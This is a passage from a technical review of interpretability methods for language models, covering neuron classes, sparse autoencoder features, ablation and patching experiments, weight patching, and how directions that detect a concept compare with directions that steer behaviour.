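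| Class | Cosine of w_in and w_out | Cosine of w_gate and w_out | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | Promotes "review" when the stream already favours it |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | Promotes "well" after "Oh" when the stream favours it |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | Lowers "again" where "meanwhile" or "instead" comes next |
| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | Promotes "these" (as in "these days") when the stream favours "nowadays" but not "these" |
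| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | Promotes "when" if the stream favours time words but not "when" |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | Promotes "there" when the stream favours words like "here" |

These six neurons aren't typical. They were chosen because their output vectors single out a few tokens very clearly, and all six are in the last few layers. Even so, the depletion neuron was hard to interpret. On some texts where "again" was plausible, its gate was slightly negative, which reversed the sign of its output and made the neuron strengthen "again".

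In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze consider representative, a quarter of all neurons write along a direction they read, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80 percent of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class. In all 12 models, the median cosine between w_in and w_out is positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last ones. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add related information to a concept and that the later ones remove information that isn't needed to predict the next token. This pattern may be specific to gated models, since in GPT-2, which has no gates, the neurons that weaken what they detect are mostly in the earlier layers.

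The class boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. Two random directions in a stream with 3,072 dimensions, the size used in Llama-3.2-3B, typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in absolute value. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 counts as "orthogonal output", although its read and write directions are far more alike than two random directions would be. Cosines close to 1 are rare, so hardly any neuron simply copies what it reads.

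The angle between two weight vectors doesn't reliably show whether they relate to the same concept. In most neurons, w_gate and w_in are nearly perpendicular, yet both may respond to the same token. For example, if w_gate is (1, 0), w_in is (0, 1) and the token's direction is (1, 1), each weight vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the token's direction. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. Requiring the input to have a positive dot product with both vectors, instead of just one, narrows the inputs that strongly activate the neuron from half of the plane to a quarter, so the neuron detects the token more precisely.

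### What the classes predict about edits

Gerstner and Schütze didn't edit any neurons, so the predictions here are inferences from the formula for a gated neuron, with the layer's input held fixed.

Suppose the cosines are exactly 0, 1 or −1, and let r be the direction that the output vector shares with a reading vector. In every class except orthogonal output, removing r from the reading vectors reduces at least one of them to zero, which makes the activation zero. Removing r from the output vector makes that vector zero, so either edit ablates the neuron. For an orthogonal output neuron, removing the direction it detects from its reading vectors also makes the activation zero, but removing that direction from its output vector does nothing. Changing what the neuron writes requires editing the output vector along the direction it writes.

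Whether such an edit lowers or raises r depends on the class. Silencing an enrichment neuron, conditional or not, leaves less of r in the stream, and silencing a depletion neuron leaves more. This can catch out anyone who relies on a token list. Take a conditional depletion neuron with w_in = −r and w_out = r, where r favours toxic words. Vocabulary projection of w_out puts toxic words at the top of the list. But the neuron contributes

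−Swish(w_gate · x) (r · x) r

which lowers r whenever r is present and the gate is open. Deleting this neuron for its toxic-looking value would make the stream more toxic. For a proportional change neuron the sign depends on the text, since w_in decides whether the neuron adds r or subtracts it, so silencing the neuron would raise r on some texts and lower it on others.

Replacing a vector separates the read and write sides more clearly. In the two conditional classes, replacing the gate vector changes where the neuron strengthens or weakens r, while replacing the output vector changes what the neuron writes in those same places. In a proportional change neuron, replacing the input vector changes which texts gain r and which lose it. The two-feature view of gated neurons suggests an edit that is possible only on the read side. Adding the same vector to w_in and w_gate changes their sum but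 not their difference. This should mainly affect strong positive activations and leave strong negative ones mostly unchanged, whereas any change to w_out affects both.

In real neurons, w_in and w_out are rarely exactly parallel or orthogonal. If their cosine is 0.7, removing the output direction from w_in leaves a vector with 71 percent of its original length. The neuron will still fire on texts that match the remainder and write its full output vector there. Removing the output direction from w_out leaves nothing. So even for neurons that Gerstner and Schütze class as enrichment, the two edits should usually have different effects.

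### Encoders and decoders

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, carried out a similar inspection of sparse autoencoder features. They compared each encoder direction with the model's token embeddings, to see which input tokens would switch the feature on, and each decoder direction with the unembedding, to see which output tokens it would promote. A side counted as interpretable if its ten top tokens had similar spellings and similar embeddings and if its scores were concentrated on few tokens. These are the average shares across layers:

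| Model | Encoder side | Decoder side |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.9% | 20.8% |

These percentages depend heavily on the cutoffs, which Liu and Deng set at the median of one chosen layer for each measure. The decoder figure for Gemma-2-9B is 50 percent with looser cutoffs at the 25th percentile and 10 percent with stricter ones at the 75th. The trends across layers are more robust. In Llama, the encoder side is often interpretable in the first few layers and almost never after the first third of the model. The interpretable share of the decoder side starts near zero and passes 50 percent in the final layer. In Gemma, both sides are most interpretable at the two ends of the model and least in the middle.

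Liu and Deng attribute the difference to the models' embeddings. Gemma uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them at the end, so the two comparisons use the same coordinates. Its encoder and decoder directions are also close, with an average cosine of about 0.8 in most layers of Gemma-2-9B. Llama uses separate matrices, and its encoder and decoder directions are much further apart. Despite the drop on the encoder side, Llama's late features may still detect something intelligible, because the stream in late layers contains a lot of information about context that a comparison with single-token embeddings can't pick up.

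A feature without a coherent token list may still do something specific. Liu and Deng also multiplied decoder directions by the next layer's query and key matrices to identify features that should strongly influence where a head attends. When they removed such a feature in a running model, the head's attention typically changed at least nine times as much as when they removed another feature of similar size.

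### From descriptions to behaviour

A token list shows a vector's direct effect on the logits, ignoring any later layers that read the vector. It also leaves out how strongly the neuron fires and what the other neurons write at the same time. In the 2020 model, a layer's top token differed from the top token of every one of its neurons in at least 68 percent of cases. The cosine between a key and a value omits the same information and doesn't specify a token.

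In one test, Ye and colleagues edited the neurons or autoencoder features linked to one attribute of an entity, such as Japan's capital, to see whether that attribute would change while others, such as its continent, stayed the same. In Gemma-2-2B, the other attributes stayed the same at least 94 percent of the time, but the intended one changed in only about 1 percent of cases with neurons and 0.2 percent with autoencoder features. The two kinds of unit were about equally describable.

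Interventions support some descriptions. When Liu and Deng set features with coherent decoder tokens to zero, the logit of the top token typically moved by 0.8 to 7.1, depending on the layer, compared with at most 0.13 for comparable features without coherent tokens. As they point out, this tests only the decoder side. The feature was already active on the chosen text, so removing it shows what its write does there, but not which other texts would activate it. Steering with a feature's decoder direction doesn't show which texts activate it either.

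One way around the problem is to identify neurons by their effect before labelling them. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) first used patching to find neurons that affect a model's answers to arithmetic problems, then labelled some by the numbers that activate them and others by the results their values promote. Gerstner and Schütze's account, in which early neurons enrich concepts and late ones clear them away, does not have this kind of support yet. They left the ablation experiments that could test it to future work.

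## Ablation and patching experiments

Ablation and activation patching usually replace a component's whole output, so they can't show whether what it detects or what it writes matters. They can separate the two if the experimenter replaces something smaller, such as a head's queries or one component's contribution to another's input.

### What each experiment holds fixed

Zero ablation leaves everything before the component unchanged, while everything after it responds to the missing output. Zero is an arbitrary value, though. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) reports noisy results from zero ablation in GPT-2 small, perhaps because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant.

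Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a set of reference texts, so it removes only the information that varies among those texts. Wang and colleagues studied sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". An average over such sentences would still have carried the information that one name occurs twice, but they instead averaged over sentences of the same form with three unrelated names.

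Some ablations test only the read side or only the write side. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) replaces a head's attention weights with equal weights on the current position and all earlier ones. The ablation leaves the value and output matrices unchanged, so it changes only how much the head attends to each position.

If activation patching changes the prediction, the difference between the component's outputs on the two texts matters for that prediction. An attention head's output can differ because the head attends to different positions, or because the same positions contain different information. Patching only the queries changes where the head attends but keeps the available content fixed, while patching only the values changes the content but keeps the attention pattern fixed.

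Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, narrows this down to one sender and one receiver:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, saving every head's output.
2. Run the original again with every head fixed at its original output, except the sender, which gets its output from the altered sentence.
3. Record what the receiver would now compute, for example its query.
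4. Run the original a last time and insert only the recorded query. Everything after the receiver recomputes as usual.

Fixing the other heads in step 2 stops the sender's change from reaching the receiver through them. The change can still pass through the MLPs in between, because their outputs are recomputed.

| Experiment on a head | What changes | What stays fixed | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
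| Zero or mean ablation | The head's output | Everything earlier | Both sides together |
| Equal attention weights | Where the head looks | Values and output matrix | Read side |
| Patching the output | The head's output | Everything earlier | Both sides together |
| Patching the queries | Where the head looks | Values and output matrix | Read side |
| Patching the values | What the head carries | Attention weights | Content |
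| Path patching into the queries | One sender's share of the query | All other inputs to the head | Read side, for one sender |

None of these experiments changes the output matrix itself, so they test the write side only through the vectors that pass through it.

### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. On 100,000 sentences like the one about Mary and John, it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time, and the average difference was 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced this difference backwards through the model.

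Path patching from each head directly to the logits identified three heads in late layers, the Name Mover Heads, which copy whatever name they attend to. On average, these heads put 59 percent of their attention on the correct name. To check what they do with it, Wang and colleagues multiplied the residual stream at a name's position by a head's value and output matrices, then applied the unembedding. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

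To find what makes the Name Movers attend to Mary rather than John, Wang and colleagues path patched every earlier head into the Name Movers' queries. Four heads had a large effect. When the queries received these heads' outputs from a sentence with unrelated names, the Name Movers attended more to John and less to Mary. Wang and colleagues called the four S-Inhibition Heads, where S stands for the subject, John.

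Wang and colleagues didn't patch the Name Movers' values, but GPT-2's architecture mostly ensures that the S-Inhibition Heads leave the copied content alone. These heads act at the last position in the sentence, and GPT-2 passes information only forwards, so their output can't reach the earlier positions of the two names, where the Name Movers pick up what they copy.

Wang and colleagues investigated what the S-Inhibition Heads write by replacing the heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. Some alterations swapped the order of the names, and others changed which name was repeated.

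| Information about the position of the repeated name | Information about which name it is | Logit gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.55 |
| Original | Random name | 2.45 |
| Original | Inverted | 1.77 |
| Inverted | Original | −0.99 |
| Inverted | Inverted | −3.16 |

A negative gap means that the model prefers John. Position matters more than identity, so the signal from the S-Inhibition Heads is mostly about position, roughly "avoid the second name". This signal changes where the Name Movers attend. The S-Inhibition Heads get it from earlier heads that detect repetition. Path patching into the S-Inhibition Heads' values had the largest effect, while patching into their queries had no significant effect, so the earlier heads change the information that the S-Inhibition Heads carry.

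The full circuit of 26 heads kept 87 percent of the logit gap when Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every other head. This figure overstates how complete the circuit is, because heads outside it can produce much of the gap when parts of the circuit are missing. Wang and colleagues also searched for sets of circuit heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and the worst set produced a discrepancy of 3.09, nearly the whole original gap.

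The circuit became a standard test case, and researchers have used it to evaluate automated circuit discovery. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) returns to the task to study when GPT-2 small gets it wrong. Later work has also been more careful about what patching one site at a time can establish. This method can miss effects that depend on two components changing together. According to *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026), if the sites influence one another through affine maps (linear plus a constant), single-site patching can't detect 30 percent of the dimensions of the space of possible cubic relationships between two sites and the output, or 71.4 percent with five sites. Those figures match the share of a cubic polynomial's terms that multiply values from different sites (3 of 10, and 40 of 56).

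### Attention knockout in factual recall

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examines how a model completes "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". Its method, attention knockout, prevents one position from attending to another by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. That attention weight becomes zero, and the remaining weights increase so that they still sum to 1. The model's parameters don't change.

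"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" tested about 1,200 facts that each model got right, in a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J. It blocked attention in 9 neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and 5 in GPT-J, because information blocked in one layer may already have moved in an earlier one. Stopping the last position from attending to the subject (such as "Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers cut the probability by 35 to 45 percent.

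Knockout blocks attention along with any information it would have retrieved, so it can't show what the heads carried. Projecting attention outputs onto the vocabulary partly shows this. In 68.2 percent of the GPT-2 queries, the top token of an attention block's output at the last position was the model's final answer in at least one layer. Blocking attention from the last position to the subject lowered that to 30.2 percent. Geva and colleagues also gave later attention blocks an early-layer version of the subject's vectors, while leaving the stream unchanged for all other components. This read-side intervention lowered the extraction rate by up to half.

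In the write-side experiments, zeroing ten successive early MLP outputs at the last subject token reduced the share of subject-related words among the vector's top 50 tokens by about 88 percent. Zeroing attention outputs at the same token reduced it by less than 30 percent. On this account, early MLPs write many facts about the subject, and later heads retrieve the one needed to complete the sentence.

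The first part doesn't hold for every model. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated such tests on 17 models. Early MLPs mattered most in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention blocks mattered more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. Two of their experiments gave conflicting results. Restoring early attention outputs in a run with a corrupted subject recovered much of the answer, but corrupting those outputs again in an otherwise restored run had little effect. Only zeroing the outputs of five successive layers clearly showed the importance of early attention. Choe and colleagues attribute the conflict to the second test not suppressing attention enough, though compensation by other components might also explain it. *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) applies the knockout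 method to Mamba, a family of models without attention heads.

### When a removed write has little effect

When Wang and colleagues removed all three Name Movers at once, the logit gap fell by only 5 percent. They repeated the path patching on the damaged model and found eight other heads that partly compensated for the loss, an effect called self-repair. They named these heads Backup Name Mover Heads.

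The mechanism works through the read side of the later heads. Removing what the Name Movers write changes where those heads attend, without changing any weights. *Copy Suppression* (2023) measured how each later head's contribution changed once the Name Movers were removed. Two heads that normally lower the copied name's logit accounted for 39 percent of the repair. The Name Movers' output draws these two heads' attention to the name, so without it they lower the logit less. The same output turns backup heads' attention away from the name, so when it is missing they attend to the name and copy it.

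McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that after they ablated one attention layer, another made up for part of the lost effect, even in models trained without dropout. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, caused this compensation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues also found late MLP layers that ordinarily lower the logit of the most likely token. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) tested individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary training text. It compared the change in a token's logit with the change in the head's direct contribution, and counted the difference as repair. It found partial repair for many late heads, and for heads in other model families.

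One remedy is to remove components in groups. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, looked for the heads that copy an IP address or domain name from a record in the prompt, in five Qwen and Gemma models. They ablated heads one at a time, then ran a second search that kept the selected heads ablated and repeatedly added whichever head did the most further damage. This can reveal a head whose importance is hidden in single ablations because another head compensates for it. They also patched in both directions, replacing a head's output on the retrieval question with its output on a control question, and the reverse. Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026), in *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, suppressed attention output in every layer from a chosen depth onwards, so that no later attention block could compensate. In their GPT-style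 model, predictions generally changed less when the suppression began later.

A write can also disappear because later components erase it. In one four-layer model, a head in the first layer writes a vector that stays in the stream until the third layer, where six heads write nearly its opposite and together cancel about 90 percent of it. To test whether these six heads respond to the vector or would write the opposite anyway, experimenters subtracted it from the value inputs of the third layer's heads only. Most of the erasing stopped, although every other component still received the vector. Removing the first head's output would also remove what the six heads respond to, so the final stream might look much the same with and without that head, even if components in the first two layers had used its output before it was erased.

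### Patching a single direction

Patching a whole head or layer replaces many things at once, so researchers also patch single directions. Take a component's state h in the current run, its state h′ on another text and a unit vector v. Patching along v gives

h + (v · (h′ − h)) v

Here v is used first to measure how the two states differ, and then as the vector that gets added. One part of v can detect the difference while another part produces all the effect of adding v.

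Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Since the second unit is always zero and the output doesn't depend on the first, only the third unit carries x to the output. Suppose we patch from a run where x is 5 into a run where x is 1. Patching along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden state from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5, as it would if the network used v to carry x. But the output changes only because the difference in the unused first unit makes the second unit nonzero, which never happens in normal operation.

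GPT-2 small's MLP output matrix maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect on the layer's output. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching it produces a chosen change in behaviour. They applied it to an MLP layer between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Movers, and measured how much each patch closed the logit gap between the two names. Patching all of the layer's activations widened the gap by 8 percent. Patching the learned direction closed it by 46.7 percent, but this fell to 13.5 percent when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the layer's output. A direction learned in the residual stream after the same layer closed the gap by 140.7 percent, which reversed it, and by 127.5 percent after a similar removal. They consider the residual stream direction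 genuine and the MLP one an illusion. They also show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to a small weight edit, so an edit that works at a layer doesn't prove that the layer held the information.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion". They apply the same test to the copying network's third unit, which plainly carries x. Removing the part of that unit's direction that the output ignores leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test appears to classify a genuine direction as illusory.

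The result holds only if the shortened vector is left at its reduced length. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the subspace it spans, which means rescaling it to length 1, and this makes the output 5 again. But the rescaled test also gives 5 for the supposedly illusory direction, because a network with a single output has only one hidden direction that affects that output, so the copying network can't be used to settle the dispute.

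The objection about GPT-2 is stronger. The MLP direction changed the model's choice of name in only 4.2 percent of cases, which Wu and colleagues took as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that circuits often spread a signal over several components, so a consistent shift of half the gap is large for one component. But both groups agree on the main fact, that the MLP layer carries hardly any information about the order of the names and the residual stream carries a good deal. Wu and colleagues' results also qualify the indirect-object circuit. Intervening on any single head in the most important layer was not enough to switch the model's answer, and intervening together on the two heads that Wang and colleagues had singled out there switched it in less than 20 percent of cases.

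Patching the whole component at the same place is a sensible check because it puts the component in a state that really occurs, but it isn't decisive. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes that even the direction Makelov and colleagues accept has a larger effect than patching the whole stream, which closed the gap by 123.6 percent. An edit along a learned direction is also never longer than the natural difference between the two states, so checking its size won't reveal a problem. Other checks look at the resulting state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) examines patches that push a model into states outside its normal range, and *reward-lens* (2026) flags patched activations that lie unusually far from a component's ordinary ones. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) tries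 to avoid the problem from the start by choosing subspaces that vary as independently as possible, without optimising for the effect of a patch.

### Moving weights between models

Sun and colleagues developed Weight Patching to distinguish components that produce a signal from those that only pass it on. The method keeps the input fixed and copies one component's weights from an instruction-tuned model into its base model. (The same kind of comparison can be made before and after safety training.) The score is how far the copy moves the base model's stream towards a direction associated with following the instruction, as a fraction of the difference between the two models. For comparison, they also copied activations between the models on the same input.

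When Llama-3.2-3B was instructed to answer in capital letters, activation patching mostly picked out heads in the middle layers, while Weight Patching mostly picked out neurons in early layers. Ablating a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring only those heads in the base model recovered little. Ablating the early neurons also damaged performance, and restoring them recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the neurons produce the signal and the heads gather and route it. Tracing back from the top 20 heads to the neurons that feed them supports this. Across six kinds of instruction, the traced neurons overlapped with those from Weight Patching by 35 percent on average, and by 54 percent for the best-matching head.

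These results cover only the six kinds of instruction for which Sun and colleagues could extract a reliable direction. Testing every neuron exactly takes about 25 hours for the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days for a 13-billion-parameter one. A gradient-based estimate takes under 30 seconds, but its top 1,000 neurons overlap with the exact test's top 1,000 by 80 percent in the smaller model and 49 percent in the larger.

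Sun and colleagues also ranked the neurons using only their read weights (gate and input) or only their write weights (output). Gate weights alone, or input weights alone, recovered a substantial part of the full ranking, while output weights alone did much worse. Restoration worked best on neurons selected by the gate and input weights together. This suggests that instruction tuning changed when these neurons activate more than what they write. Transplanting only the read weights and measuring behaviour would give stronger evidence, because the ranking results mainly show which weights are best for finding the neurons. For heads, Sun and colleagues always moved the query and output matrices together, so their results don't separate the two sides.

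## Directions that detect a concept and directions that change behaviour

A probe and a steering vector are both external to the model. The probe reads from the residual stream, but the model doesn't use its output, and the steering vector is added to the stream. Comparing the two on one model therefore tests the representation in the stream, not any component's weights. The comparison still matters for editing weights, because the vector to remove or insert may well come from a probe or from a difference between average activations.

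### Between the discriminant and the mean difference

A comparison of one probe with one steering vector has two weaknesses. One vector may steer better merely because the experimenter pushed harder, and a direction somewhere between them might beat both. Sadeghi and Becker tried to deal with both problems. They started from the discriminant S⁻¹m, which corrects the mean difference m for the unrelated variation S. With thousands of coordinates and fewer examples than coordinates, S has no inverse, so they added a constant λ to its diagonal:

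w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ m

Along an axis where the unrelated variance is e, this divides m's component by e + λ. A small λ corrects m strongly, and a very large λ leaves its direction almost unchanged. They measured λ in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the earlier two-coordinate example with a correlation of 0.9, τ is 1, and the corrected direction is 42 degrees from m at λ = 0, 24 degrees at λ = τ and 5 degrees at λ = 10τ.

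The experiments covered 14 such directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, at a layer slightly before the middle of each model. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers to 817 questions, and steering had to make the true answer more likely relative to the best false one. For sentiment, the probe was applied to 2,000 reviews, and steering had to favour words like "great" over words like "terrible" when the prompt was the opening of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was".

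They compared all the directions at strengths that disturbed neutral text equally, so that none would look better only because it was applied more strongly. They steered the model on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia and measured how far the next-token predictions moved, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. They then measured each direction's effect on truthfulness or sentiment at the strength where this divergence reached a fixed level, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats. Two directions could still disturb the actual task by different amounts, because this method controls disturbance only on neutral text.

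The best detectors lay near λ = τ. They ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96 to 98 percent of the time, compared with 60 to 89 percent for m. The best steering directions lay much closer to m, with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The table gives steering effects as a multiple of m's effect.

| Concept and model | λ = τ | λ = 10τ | λ = 100τ | λ = τ, matched texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
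| Truthfulness, Llama | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.29 |
| Truthfulness, Qwen | 0.25 | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.19 |
| Truthfulness, Gemma | 0.64 | 1.07 | 1.03 | 1.30 |
| Sentiment, Llama | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.29 | 0.22 |
| Sentiment, Qwen | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment, Gemma | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.16 | 0.54 |

For sentiment, the size of an intermediate direction's advantage over m depended on which text the probe read. Sadeghi and Becker chose the direction on one half of the held-out reviews, and it steered 27 to 56 percent better than m on the other half. In that experiment, the probe read the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When the probe read the steering prompt itself (the "matched texts" column), the gain disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 percent in Qwen. For truthfulness in Gemma, however, matching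 the texts produced a gain of 87 percent, mainly because m lost two thirds of its effect. So it isn't safe to assume that either m or any fixed point between m and the discriminant is the best steering vector.

The separation between detecting and steering was much more stable, appearing in all six combinations of model and concept with matched texts. Sadeghi and Becker also repeated the original experiment at ten depths in each model, which gave 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. In 59 of them, the best steering directions lay closer to m than the best detectors did. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where m did not steer at all. The two groups did not overlap in 55 cases, although the rule allows overlap. Multiplying or dividing the budget by four did not change the conclusion.

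They also tried rotating the stream towards a direction instead of adding it. The separation held in the four combinations where rotation was strong enough to use up the budget. Rotation made an intermediate direction look 73 percent better than m for truthfulness in Llama and 40 percent better in Qwen. But their method rotates by an amount that depends on the text, and its rotations towards the intermediate directions were larger on the test questions than on the neutral sentences, so those gains are hard to interpret.

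### Why good detectors steer weakly

If behaviour responds only to the part of the push that lies along m, a direction's effect at a fixed budget, relative to m's, is its cosine with m multiplied by how many times harder one can push along it than along m. At the detecting end of the family, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard as along m. Most of the detector's length serves to cancel unrelated variation, and adding that part to the stream disturbs the model's predictions with little effect on the concept.

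This rule predicted the region of best steering in all six main combinations, but it predicted the size of the effect less accurately. For sentiment in Qwen at λ = 100τ, it predicted 1.19 times m's effect and the measured effect was 1.51 times, so some of the push perpendicular to m also changed behaviour there.

The mismatch between detection and steering was most extreme in Gemma. Its mean difference, m, put only 60 percent of random pairs in the right order for truthfulness and 63 percent for sentiment, where chance is 50 percent. Adding m still shifted the truthfulness margin almost as much as in Qwen and nearly twice as much as in Llama, so m was a working steering vector despite its poor probing score. However, the margin is a difference in log-likelihood, and shifting it does not necessarily change which answer the model gives.

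The results concern directions computed from a formula, and a trained probe can give a different direction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) used trained probes as steering vectors on three tasks. In Llama-2-7B, the probe had a somewhat higher success rate than the mean difference on all three. In Gemma-2-2B, it was slightly better on sentiment but much worse on the other two. For example, its success rate at reducing toxicity was 63 percent, barely above the unsteered model's, compared with 71 percent for the mean difference. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested both methods on many concepts in Gemma-2-2B-it. The mean difference raised a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency by at least 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 2, but the linear probe didn't. A probe's weights can therefore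 make a good steering vector, but the probe's accuracy as a detector doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Carrying directions to another model

If probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object, they should need different rules for moving to another model. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the streams of their three models on 12,800 neutral texts, without concept labels. A steering vector v is a displacement, so the map M from the first model to the second sends it to Mv. To use a probe w in the second model, one maps that model's stream back to the first and applies w there. This is equivalent to multiplying w by the transpose of the reverse map. Yao and colleagues' rules for a change of coordinates have the same form, except that Sadeghi and Becker fitted the reverse map separately instead of inverting M.

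The three models and two concepts gave twelve transfers. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 percent of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. The transferred mean differences produced 44 to 93 percent of the effect of the target model's own mean difference and did worse than the probes in 11 of the 12 transfers. For a third concept, whether the model could answer a question at all, the probes kept 89 to 96 percent and the mean differences 30 to 79 percent.

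This suggests that the models are more alike in how a concept can be read than in how it can be changed, but the evidence is modest. The two percentages measure different things, and ranking scores near their maximum hide losses. On a scale with no maximum, the probes transferred better in 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts much worse than neutral text, which may have hurt the steering vectors more. Under thresholds Sadeghi and Becker fixed in advance, nine cases were inconclusive.

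A control experiment gives stronger evidence that the two roles differ. It kept the starting vector and the neutral texts the same and changed only the rule for moving the vector between models. With the rule for displacements, Gemma's mean differences steered Llama and Qwen 62 to 81 percent as well as those models' own mean differences did. With the rule for probes, the same vectors had almost no effect, between −13 and 7 percent. Probes moved into Gemma kept 86 to 91 percent of their performance with the rule for probes, but at most 17 percent with the rule for displacements.

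Two of the transfers also show that a vector's direction may reveal little about its effect. The sentiment vectors from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own mean difference, yet produced about 70 percent of its effect. Most of the length of Gemma's mean difference seems to lie along directions unrelated to sentiment.

### Invented entities

The widest reported gap between detection and control concerns questions about invented entities. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it 50 such questions, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 matching questions about real entities. A linear probe separated the two sets perfectly from layer 5 onwards, but the model still made up answers to most of the questions about invented entities. The direction that detected invented entities was about 83 degrees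 from the one that made the model decline to answer (cosine 0.12).

Both directions used for that figure come from short lists of tokens. For the detecting direction, Galeone and colleagues averaged the unembedding rows of five cautious openings ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracted the average of five confident ones ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). For the refusal direction, they took the average of "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" and subtracted the average of "The", "Yes", "is" and "It".

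The lists overlap. "I" and "The" are on the same side in both directions and raise the cosine, while "It" is on opposite sides and lowers it. If the rows of different tokens were perpendicular and equally long, the shared tokens alone would give a cosine of

(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√(10/25) × √(8/16)) = 0.11

which is nearly all of the measured 0.12. Real unembedding rows aren't perpendicular, so this is a rough check. But it suggests a dull explanation for the finding that the cosine stayed between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, since the token lists were the same in all of them. Galeone and colleagues also found almost the same value before and after instruction tuning (0.1197 and 0.1200) and concluded that pretraining fixes the geometry. Since both directions depend only on the unembedding matrix, this shows that tuning hardly changed those rows. What the model put into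 the stream did change. Before tuning, real entities scored higher on the detecting direction, and afterwards invented ones did.

Galeone and colleagues computed a second detecting direction without the token lists, by subtracting the average stream for real entities from the average for invented ones. This direction also separated the two sets perfectly, but its cosine with the refusal direction was −0.06, and adding it made the model refuse less and invent more. This is better evidence than the 0.12 that the direction that detects invented entities differs from the one that causes refusal, because it includes a test of behaviour. The two detecting directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.11, so no single direction detects invented entities.

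The mean difference steered backwards here, although mean differences steered well in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, probably because of the choice of examples. Adding a mean difference shifts the stream towards whatever distinguishes the two groups of examples, which may not include the behaviour that someone wants to change. Galeone and colleagues contrasted two kinds of question, and the model answered most of both kinds, so the average difference may contain little related to refusing. For their third concept, Sadeghi and Becker contrasted questions a model couldn't answer with questions it could, and the model had said that it didn't know in 68 to 92 percent of the first group. Adding that difference made the models abstain more often.

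Adding the detecting direction built from tokens cut made-up answers from about 70 to about 40 percent and caused no refusals on 50 questions about real entities, so calling it "failed control" is also an overstatement. The drop is unsurprising because the vector raises the logits of "Unfortunately" and "I".

### The 15-degree rotation

Galeone and colleagues then tried to close the gap by rotating the detecting direction towards the refusal direction:

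d(θ) = cos θ · d_detect + sin θ · d_perp

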